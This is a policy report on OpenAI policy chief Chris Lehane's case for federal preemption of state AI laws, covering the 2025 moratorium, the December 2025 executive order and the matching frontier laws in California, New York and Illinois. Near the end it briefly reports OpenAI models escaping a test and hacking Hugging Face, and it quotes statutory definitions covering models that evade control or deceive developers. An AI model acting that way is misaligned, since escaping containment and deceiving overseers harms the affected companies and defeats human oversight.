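# Chris Lehane's case for federal preemption of state AI laws

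## What preemption means, and what Lehane asked for in March 2025

Chris Lehane, a former Democratic political strategist, is the chief global affairs officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He leads its policy work, and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, still described him as its policy chief in November 2026. Since March 2025 he has argued that one national framework should govern the most capable AI systems and override state laws on the same risks.

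Under the supremacy clause of the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law on the same matter. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can set a floor, a national minimum that leaves states free to demand more. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states make employers pay above it. Congress can also set a ceiling, a standard that states may not exceed. Nutrition labels on packaged food work roughly like that, since a state may not require a panel that differs from the federal one. Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject even if it writes no federal rule of its own.

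Such a bare prohibition was a real possibility for AI in early 2025, because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law to serve as a floor or ceiling. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who argued for preemption in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), wrote of a "regulatory void" that individual states had begun to fill. Congress had considered a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests AI models, a basis in statute, but had let it lapse. President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI. Without the state laws, little beyond general law, such as negligence and fraud, would have bound an AI developer.

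OpenAI had fought California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, harder than any other state measure. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) calls it the first bill at state or national level to focus on extreme risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks before release and build in a way to shut them down completely. They would also have faced liability if a model caused or materially enabled "critical harms". Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

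OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had written to Wiener that August to oppose the bill. The letter supported the aim of safe development but called for "a federally-driven set of AI policies, rather than a patchwork of state laws". Wiener replied, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), that the company had not criticised a single provision. He had a point, at least about the emphasis, because Kwon's main argument was about who should regulate and would have applied to a well-drafted California bill as much as to a bad one. Seven months later Lehane made the same argument to the White House, which had asked for suggestions.

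### The exchange

Lehane made his request in OpenAI's response to a public consultation on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan. The consultation drew 10,068 responses, according to NITRD, the federal research-coordination office that published them. OpenAI's response, dated 13 March 2025, was 15 pages long. It set out a corporate position, and Lehane signed it. It contained five sets of proposals, on preemption, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. Preemption came first and took up little more than a page.

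On that page Lehane (2025) proposed that the Commerce Department give AI companies a single "front door" to the federal government, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. Under the proposal, a developer of any size could give officials access to its models and to what it had learned about their risks, "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, officials would coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models, examine foreign models for back doors, and share classified intelligence about threats with the developer. They would also make it easier for the developer to get government contracts and protect any information it shared.

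In return, a participating company would receive "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane's one example of such a regulation was SB 1047. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

Lehane's wording supports two readings of how much state law would have been preempted. He opened the section by offering companies relief from "the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states, which sounds like everything from deepfakes to health insurance. The clause that sets out the benefit is far narrower and mentions only rules on frontier model security, though the word "including" leaves room for other liability protections that he did not specify. A company could reasonably have hoped that word would cover protection from private lawsuits, while a state attorney general could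 reasonably have read it as covering only state safety statutes.

The form of the preemption was also unusual. When Congress preempts a state law, it normally does so for everyone the law covers. Lehane's plan would have exempted only the companies that volunteered, so California might have enforced a frontier AI law against one developer but not its competitor.

Lehane did not say which tests officials would run, how much access would earn the exemption, or what would happen if the testers found something dangerous. Earlier in the same document, he listed among OpenAI's principles that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable when they don't, but the preemption section did not make this a requirement.

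Lehane put the bargain more bluntly in an interview for a Bloomberg story that Insurance Journal carried. He said part of the incentive for sharing models "ought to be that you don't have to go through the state stuff", and that state rules would not be "anywhere near as good" as what the federal level would offer. This was a forecast, because the federal rules did not exist and OpenAI had not proposed any binding ones.

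The same week, Lehane gave a second interview, published as Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*. He argued that state legislators were treating AI like social media, whereas OpenAI saw it as closer to electricity, which other systems run on. The comparison fits awkwardly with his case for preemption, since state commissions regulate retail electricity sales in most of the United States. He also said that perhaps the biggest risk was now "missing out on the opportunity", and that companies like OpenAI had become "pretty comfortable" with how they released their products. Axios compared this with the May 2023 testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had asked Congress for a licensing agency and independent audits. Both men wanted the federal government to take the lead, but Altman had asked for a regulator that could deny companies a license.

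### Testing the patchwork argument

The case for overriding the states relied on the "patchwork", the industry's word for differing state AI laws that apply to the same company. Supporters argued that a developer releases one model to the whole country, so if each state writes its own definitions, reporting deadlines and safety standards, the developer must satisfy all of them or build different versions for different states. Roberts imagined as many as 50 safety standards, each with its own reporting agency. Supporters also argued that large companies can pay for that while small ones may not manage, and that the largest state can set policy for people who never voted there.

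Lehane also wrote that state laws give Chinese developers an advantage because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is a weak argument for preemption in particular, because a federal statute would also be easier to enforce against American companies. The argument therefore counts against regulation at every level of government or at none.

Lehane's argument drew much of its persuasive force from the figure of 781 AI-related bills. The figure came from a tracker maintained by the consulting firm MultiState, which warns that it defines "AI-related" broadly. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that the tracker includes bills on study committees, school budgets, driverless cars and facial recognition. It also includes "right to compute" bills, which limit a state's power to restrict AI, so developers need no relief from them. Different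 definitions give very different totals. Byte Back's *2025 by the numbers* (2025) counted 459 bills on 23 March, the same month that MultiState's count rose to 893.

Very few of these bills concerned frontier models. Early in 2025 Inside Privacy (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, picked out three:

- California's SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, then little more than a statement of intent to set safeguards.
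- An Illinois bill that would have required risk assessments every 90 days and yearly outside audits.
- A Rhode Island bill that would have made developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for injuries their models caused to people who were not users.

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) gives a fuller count that covers most of the year. It excludes bills with little bearing on private companies, which leaves 210. It classes 2.9 percent of these, or six or seven bills, as bills on frontier or foundation models, and names five states: California, New York, Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois. Michigan's bill arrived only in June. Adding the paper's separate "AI safety" category brings the total to only around twenty. Half a dozen bills out of 781 is less than one percent. The two figures come from different trackers and different months, so the exact fraction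 means little, but no sensible correction would make it large.

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 144, or about one in eight, according to the final tally in MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. When the firm examined the 136 laws on its list that November, it found that 110 placed no mandate on private developers or deployers of AI, and that 65 dealt with deepfakes. Only one, SB 53, was a frontier safety law, meaning a law on severe risks from frontier models. A second frontier safety bill, New York's RAISE Act, was awaiting the governor's decision.

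Nobody could have known in March which bills would survive, and that uncertainty is itself a burden. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said he knew of no other field in which legislators had introduced 800 bills within 70 days. A single statute can also burden the whole industry. SB 1047 would have applied to any frontier developer doing business in California, which in practice meant all of them. But the complaint there is that one large state would set national policy, not that state laws would form a patchwork. Matching state laws would fix conflicts between states, while only Congress can limit California's reach.

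State laws can also differ without conflicting. In the drafts that Phillips-Robins and Singer compared that July, California gave developers fifteen days to report a serious safety incident, and New York gave them seventy-two hours. A company that reports within seventy-two hours satisfies both. It has to meet the stricter state's requirement and do some extra paperwork, and whether that is too much of a burden depends on the rule.

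The best evidence for a costly patchwork was the bills on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had passed a broad law on the subject in 2024, and legislators in more than a dozen states had introduced versions of it by early 2025. These bills would have covered far more businesses than a frontier law, including employers and lenders that only use AI. None of the new bills became law that year. Lehane had used the total number of state bills to justify preemption, but the protection he specified would have applied to only a handful of them. It would not have preempted any of the discrimination bills, because they had nothing to do with frontier model security.

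OpenAI later narrowed the claim. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork of "some subset of the 1,000" bills then moving through the states.

### What would have replaced state duties

Some of the sharpest doubt about OpenAI's plan for preemption came from Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, who was not fond of state AI laws and had been among the early critics of SB 1047. He told The Verge "it confuses me a little bit", even though he had thought about the subject a great deal. *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* (Nguyen, 2025) connected his remark with a gap in the plan, which offered no national framework to replace the state laws. OpenAI did not respond to Nguyen's request for comment.

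Ball later advised the White House on AI, and Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported his next move. Between the two jobs, he returned to the bill counts in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote in *What's up with the States?* that the vast majority of the 1,000 state bills were "not worthy of concern" and that only several dozen were regulatory in substance. He knew of just two on frontier safety, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and thought both were reasonably well made. He conceded this even though he still regarded the flow of state bills as a problem.

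On one reading, Lehane's scheme had more substance than it seemed to. If states kept their frontier laws, a developer that refused federal review would have remained subject to them, which would have given it a reason to accept review in exchange for the exemption. Federal testers could also have done things that California's could not, such as checking a model's knowledge of weapons against classified information. That is a good reason to have federal testing, but it does not explain why the testing should be optional.

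Another difficulty with this reading is that the incentive depends on the laws Lehane wanted to discourage. In March 2025 no state had a frontier safety law to exempt developers from, so they would have had little reason, beyond contracts and intelligence, to submit their models. If states had then passed such laws, developers could have escaped them by joining a programme whose minimum terms nobody had written down.

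SB 1047 would have required a developer to test its largest models, keep the means to shut them down, and answer in court for critical harms. The March proposal would have required none of this. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted that summer that leading companies already published safety policies and test results, though inconsistently, and that no law required them to. The voluntary scheme would have left those practices to the companies' discretion and given officials a closer view of them. OpenAI's support for mandatory federal rules came later. Under the March 2025 terms, a developer could still have released a model that did badly in a federal test, and Lehane had named no condition under which the developer would lose its protection from state laws.

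## The 2025 moratorium and the White House executive order

In May 2025, two months after OpenAI's submission, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a much blunter form of preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. States and cities could have kept such laws on the books but not enforced them, and the bill contained no federal AI standard to replace them.

The moratorium's main clause covered "any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, with a few exceptions. To show how unusual this was, *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) compared it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. That act stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut back federal rules on the same subjects, so there was a precedent for overriding state law without replacing it. But states kept their laws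 on airport zoning, pilots' licences and damaged luggage. Congress chose a few aspects of air travel after decades of experience with it, whereas the moratorium covered nearly any law a state might write about AI.

Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the sixty votes it usually needs to end debate. But the Senate's Byrd Rule confines such bills to budgetary matters, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, changed the ban to require states to stop enforcing their AI laws only if they wanted a share of new funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. Mondaq's *Senate Overwhelmingly Rejects AI Regulation Moratorium* puts that funding at $500 million. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted Cruz's version as budgetary.

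Senators also added an exception for "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that apply to AI the same way they apply to everything else. The exception would have protected a fraud statute but probably not a new version of SB 1047.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the ban, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on matters such as child safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But the exempted laws could apply to AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden", a condition quoted in Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium*. A company could have used that condition to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to save. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, called the compromise "a brand-new shield against litigation and state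 regulation", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

Opponents of the moratorium came from both parties. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, while Mondaq reports that 44 attorneys general backed a letter of 16 May. The attorneys general warned in that letter that they would lose the means to act against deepfake scams, discriminatory algorithms and deceptive marketing of AI, when no comprehensive federal law could be used instead.

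After the compromise collapsed, Blackburn joined Cantwell and Senator Susan Collins in sponsoring an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July 2025, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz voted to strike it once the deal had failed.

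### Where OpenAI stood

The moratorium went well beyond the exemption that Lehane had requested in March for developers that accepted federal testing. It would have covered AI in hiring, lending and health insurance as well as frontier models. It would also have imposed no conditions on companies, so a developer that refused federal testing would have gained as much as one that accepted it. Developers would have lost the main reason to volunteer under Lehane's scheme, because states could not have enforced the laws from which it offered an exemption.

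Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* compared industry submissions to the White House and found that TechNet, a trade group, had specifically suggested a moratorium. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had asked for preemption in various forms.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to addressing the moratorium in May, after Cruz had floated the idea at a Senate hearing. He told Cruz how difficult it would be to comply with fifty different sets of rules. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* includes the exchange among tech leaders' welcoming reactions, but a national standard would have met Altman's complaint just as well as a ban. Neither his answer nor the March submission amounts to an endorsement of the moratorium, and neither shows what Lehane thought of it.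 After the vote, OpenAI kept arguing for a single national approach, including in its August letter to Newsom about California's legislation.

Republicans in Congress began another attempt on 20 November, this time to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Four days later, before the text was public, Bullock wrote that he expected the attempt to fail. He argued that a new moratorium would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and that its sponsors would have to offer a substantive federal AI policy to win them. The attempt did fail, and the White House turned to an executive order.

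### The order of 11 December 2025

President Trump signed the order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December. He argued that investment would dry up if companies "had to get 50 different approvals from 50 different states", as quoted in NationofChange's *Trump order targets state AI laws as critics cite Big Tech influence* (2025). His AI adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks, predicted "50 different AI models for 50 different states". Neither description fits California's frontier safety law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't need the state's approval for a model and can comply with both requirements without building a separate version for Californians.

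Trump used the order to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- He gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws and refer them to the task force.
- He directed the department to set conditions under which states with such laws could lose some of their remaining federal broadband grants.
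- He told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain within 90 days when that ban overrides state laws that make developers alter a model's output.

The FTC instruction seems to be based on the idea that a developer deceives its users if a state makes it change a truthful answer. This comes closer to preemption than the rest of the order because it starts from an existing federal statute. But a policy statement only gives the agency's view of that statute, and a court would still have to agree.

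Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would set one national framework and override conflicting state laws. The draft was to spare state laws on child safety, states' own purchases of AI and some aspects of data centre infrastructure. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* points out that the list of exceptions ended with "other topics as shall be determined", which left the law's reach open. The exceptions applied to the proposed legislation and did not bar the task force from suing over a state law on one of the protected subjects, although Sacks said that the administration would not push back on "kid safety".

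### Why an order cannot preempt state law

The supremacy clause gives priority over state law to the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes, and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal staff. A president can use one to send lawyers to court or, where a statute allows it, to set conditions on a grant, but not to cancel a state law. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) adds that Congress had not delegated any power to preempt state AI laws, and concludes that Trump's aim was to intimidate states into backing down.

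OpenAI had accepted this limit nine months earlier. The footnote in Lehane's March submission reads: "Federal preemption over existing or prospective state laws will require an act of Congress." National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025), published three days before Trump signed the order, predicted that opponents would cite the sentence in court as an admission by one of the order's main beneficiaries. That would be awkward for OpenAI but probably not important to the case, because judges decide the president's powers from the Constitution and statutes and are not bound by a company's view. The footnote also does not contradict the order Trump signed, which did not declare any state law void.

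In a LinkedIn post written after the AI Safety Institute had become CAISI, Lehane named three paths to a national standard. Congress could pass a law, the states could pass matching laws, or the president could issue an executive order exempting companies from state rules if they joined CAISI's voluntary testing. The third path was the same exchange proposed in March, but without Congress. It contradicts the reasoning in OpenAI's own footnote, under which a president could not grant that exemption. CAISI was no better placed to grant it, since it had no basis in statute. A president could have ordered CAISI to offer the tests, but a state could still have enforced its law against a company that passed them all.

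Trump's order also differed from the one in Lehane's post by requiring nothing of developers. If the task force defeated a state law, a company that had never given CAISI access to its models would benefit as much as one that had.

### One rulebook, two roles

On 13 February 2026, two months after the order, Fox News published Lehane's opinion article *AI raises the stakes for national security*, which did not mention the order. Lehane (2026) proposed his own division of labour, in which the federal government would set one standard for the most powerful AI systems and the states would look after consumer protection, civil rights and the use of AI in schools, workplaces and public services. He called this "one rulebook with two clear roles".

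Lehane's main argument was that the worst risks call for prevention, which takes technical expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has. He wrote that states acting alone are often forced into "a liability-only approach", in which they hold companies responsible after the harm. His point about classified systems is a good one, for the same reasons that federal testing was attractive in March. His point about liability is harder to reconcile with SB 53, which he praised in the same article as landmark legislation, because the law's duty to publish a safety framework applies before anything has gone wrong.

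Lehane compared his plan to car safety, where federal standards require seatbelts and airbags before a car reaches the road. CAISI's tests were voluntary, so the comparison supports a stricter federal regime than the one he had asked for in March 2025, and perhaps stricter than he intended.

In the article, Lehane's position also differed somewhat in substance from the White House's. The only state law Trump had singled out in his order was Colorado's 2024 statute on algorithmic discrimination, which concerned decisions about jobs, loans and school admissions. Lehane's division of federal and state roles leaves civil rights and the workplace to the states. That seems to include the Colorado law, though he did not say so himself.

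### The criticism from CSIS

Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticised the order the day after Trump signed it. He called preemption "a worthwhile goal", but in CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, he objected to attacking state laws before a federal framework existed. He saw little evidence that those laws had slowed AI development. He also noted that Congress had been working on a comprehensive privacy law for more than twenty years, so states had reason to doubt that a federal replacement would arrive. He conceded that differing state laws on privacy and data breaches had become a burden, especially for small firms, and that AI laws might become one too.

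Mehta also argued that the order went against public opinion, citing a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults said government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed the development of AI capabilities. Only 9 percent said that "government should prioritize developing AI capabilities as quickly as possible". The answers did not distinguish between federal and state government, so someone who wanted a strict federal law to replace every state law could have been among the 80 percent. The poll is therefore good evidence that the public opposes a moratorium that removes state rules without adding federal ones, but weak evidence about which government people want to write the rules.

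Trump defended the order by arguing that America had to match China, where one man's decision settles the matter. Sacks said that officials would go after only "the most onerous examples of state regulations", as LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* reported. His assurance addresses the complaint that the order was too broad, but not Mehta's main point, because a state that lost an onerous law would still have had no federal law in its place.

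### What followed in 2026

The first test came in Colorado, where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026 to block the state's discrimination law before it took effect on 30 June. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law. Its lawyers argued that the statute violated the Equal Protection Clause, not that the president's order or any other federal AI policy overrode it. They said the statute would push companies to take race and sex into account by making them guard against unintended differences in outcome between groups, and that it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. xAI also brought claims under the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the Commerce Clause. The Commerce Clause claim is closest to the patchwork argument, since courts use that clause to strike down state laws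 that burden interstate trade too heavily.

Cooper, Weaver and colleagues report in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on an injunction. On 14 May, before the court ruled, the state repealed the law and replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, companies must tell people when an automated system helps decide matters such as a job or a loan, and must explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. Developers must document their systems' known risks and limitations, but the new law omits many of the provisions that the Justice Department had attacked.

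The White House could reasonably count this as a success, though the lawsuit may not have been the only cause. Businesses had opposed the 2024 law from the start, and Colorado had already postponed it. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that federal officials still named the law in another proposal against state AI laws in July, two months after its repeal. The lawsuit was still going on in late October.

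Minnesota kept its ban on AI tools that "nudify" people by generating realistic nude images from ordinary photographs. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after it passed to sue. The judge did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and xAI appealed the same day (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

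Neither case concerned frontier safety, the subject of the state rules Lehane had sought relief from. SB 53 took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026.

The legislative half of the order led to the White House's National AI Legislative Framework of March 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, treats the framework and the litigation task force as parts of one campaign against state regulation. The task force can go to court under existing executive powers, but the framework has no legal force until Congress enacts it. Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules by 26 October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Some Democrats opposed the order, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts had introduced a bill to stop the administration from spending federal money on it.

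Most state legislators took little notice of Trump's warning. They had introduced more AI bills by June 2026 than in the previous year, according to a count by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reported in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). This count has the same weakness as the figure of 781 bills in Lehane's submission. But some of the new duties are already in force. Since 1 October, for instance, employers in Connecticut have had to disclose in their official layoff notices whether AI played a part, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

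## Reverse federalism: seeking matching laws in large states

Lehane had named three paths to a national standard on LinkedIn, and only one, matching state laws, needed nothing from Congress or the president. By the spring of 2026 OpenAI was lobbying more and more in state capitals, and Lehane was calling this approach "reverse federalism". In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, published on 20 May, he told the reporter Brendan Bordelon that OpenAI wanted "a bunch of the big states" to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice.

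The plan begins with a few large states passing nearly the same frontier safety law. Developers then comply everywhere, largely because the law applies to the model and its developer, regardless of where customers are. For example, people in every state can read a safety framework that a company publishes to satisfy California. Developers also can't easily avoid the states that pass these laws. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

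In the last step, Congress adopts the shared rules as federal law, and states can no longer go beyond them. OpenAI (2026) made this company policy in its 3 June agenda, which supports preempting state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework exists. Reverse federalism is therefore a slower way to reach preemption, and the states that write the standard would eventually give up control of it.

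Lehane told Politico that he had modelled the plan on state privacy laws. Technology lobbyists had secured near-identical privacy laws in many states while Congress failed to pass a federal one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly to give the public more confidence in AI. The privacy precedent shows that an industry can get states to copy one another's laws, but it does not show that this leads Congress to pass a federal law.

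He also described working through governors, whom he called "incredibly important". A governor can refuse to sign a bill unless legislators change it. Lehane said that California's Gavin Newsom and New York's Kathy Hochul were particularly sensitive to the risk that an overly strict law would drive AI business away from their states.

### Three laws on one template

The California, New York and Illinois laws all cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They also share a definition of catastrophic risk, set out in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single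 incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Disclosure filings start 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits start 1 January 2028 |
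| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

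In a safety framework, a developer describes how it defines and assesses catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies before release, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that developers write their own frameworks, and a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one.

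Illinois tries to make such promises more reliable by requiring audits. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, but does not certify that a model is safe. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. In California and New York, a developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors.

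The penalties are small for large developers, for whom $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For the models it covered, that maximum was at least $10 million. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's yearly audits and 72-hour reporting deadline. New York and Illinois have since restored the deadline, and Illinois has also restored the audits, so the later states have added to California's standard as well as copied it.

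Only California's law is fully in force. New York has been preparing to enforce its own. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported on 18 November that Attorney General Letitia James had announced an enforcement unit and that a separate state office had opened registration for developers. In Illinois, the first compulsory audits are more than a year away, and Congress could override them before they start.

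Illinois's law also preempts local AI regulation, so Chicago cannot add rules of its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Another clause lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated as substantially equivalent. This resembles the exchange Lehane proposed in March 2025, except that Illinois decides which federal standards qualify.

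### Did OpenAI weaken the laws it now supports?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken SB 1047 and SB 53. He said the company had also weakened the RAISE Act, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. Calvin is not a neutral source, since OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53.

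The history of the RAISE Act fits Lehane's account. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that New York and California at first differed markedly on definitions, obligations and penalties. Hochul then signed the New York bill on condition of an amendment that brought it close to SB 53. The change came at the governor's stage, but its timing doesn't show who caused it. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping both laws through the governors, which is better evidence of the company's influence, though a lobbyist has some reason to exaggerate.

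Lehane and Calvin disagree more about whether the outcome was good than about what happened. If a state with a stricter bill copies another state's looser law, both "mirroring," Lehane's term, and "watering down," Calvin's, could accurately describe the result.

Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said that the governor's decisions on AI "are not engineered by any one stakeholder" and called any suggestion otherwise a "slap in the face" to the many people who had helped write California's laws. She added that nobody had "an outsized seat at this table". She denied that OpenAI controlled the outcome, but did not rule out that it had considerable influence. Hochul's office did not answer Politico's request for comment.

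Calvin would have predicted that OpenAI would push Illinois for a copy of the California and New York laws without audits, but in May the company endorsed the bill with the audits in it. He called OpenAI's earlier lobbying "extremely reactive and haphazard" and thought Illinois looked "more like a deliberate reset". The endorsement is hard to explain if OpenAI only wanted to hold every state to the weakest version available, though it required little of the company in the short run, given the 2028 start date.

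### How much a state may add

Nine days after Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed what he considered the essential elements of a matching law:

- a documented safety framework, with risk assessments that the developer makes public
- reports of serious safety incidents
- independent, objective audits

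Lehane wrote that California, New York and Illinois had aligned on these elements, although only Illinois required audits. A state that copied California's law exactly would therefore not meet every item on his list.

He accepted that legislators often add provisions to win votes, but warned that unless they were disciplined about the essentials, the country risked "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws. Such laws, he wrote, would be hard to enforce and would divert resources from safety, especially at start-ups and small companies. The concern about small companies applies little to the three laws he was praising, because their frameworks and audits are required only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a small company that trains no frontier model has no duties under them.

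Lehane also warned against "mission creep". He said states should not manage significant national security risks, make national security decisions "on behalf of the whole country", or carry out technical reviews that federal experts could do better. The boundary is unclear because all three laws define catastrophic risk partly by weapons and cyberattacks. He probably meant that a state may require a developer to disclose how it handles such risks, but should not test the model or decide whether it can be released.

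Massachusetts soon tested whether Lehane would accept additional state requirements. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state's legislators were seeking the strictest state safeguards in the country, which OpenAI warned would cause confusion. When Lehane listed the state laws OpenAI supported that September, he included the California, New York and Illinois laws but only the independent audits from the Massachusetts bill. New York may pose the same problem. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul said in September the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". SB 1047 had contained a similar requirement.

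### OpenAI asks California for more

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. In August OpenAI asked California to amend the law so that developers would have to notify an organisation promptly if a model under development or evaluation broke through the organisation's security and reached protected systems or confidential information.

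Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had originally opposed SB 53. Lehane left this out in September when he wrote that OpenAI "has supported" the law, which is true only of the period after it passed.

The incident also exposed the risk that states copying one another's laws will copy the gaps too. Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, but it might not cover a break-in that only exposed another company's data.

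On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed four more California bills. Newsom signed all of them:

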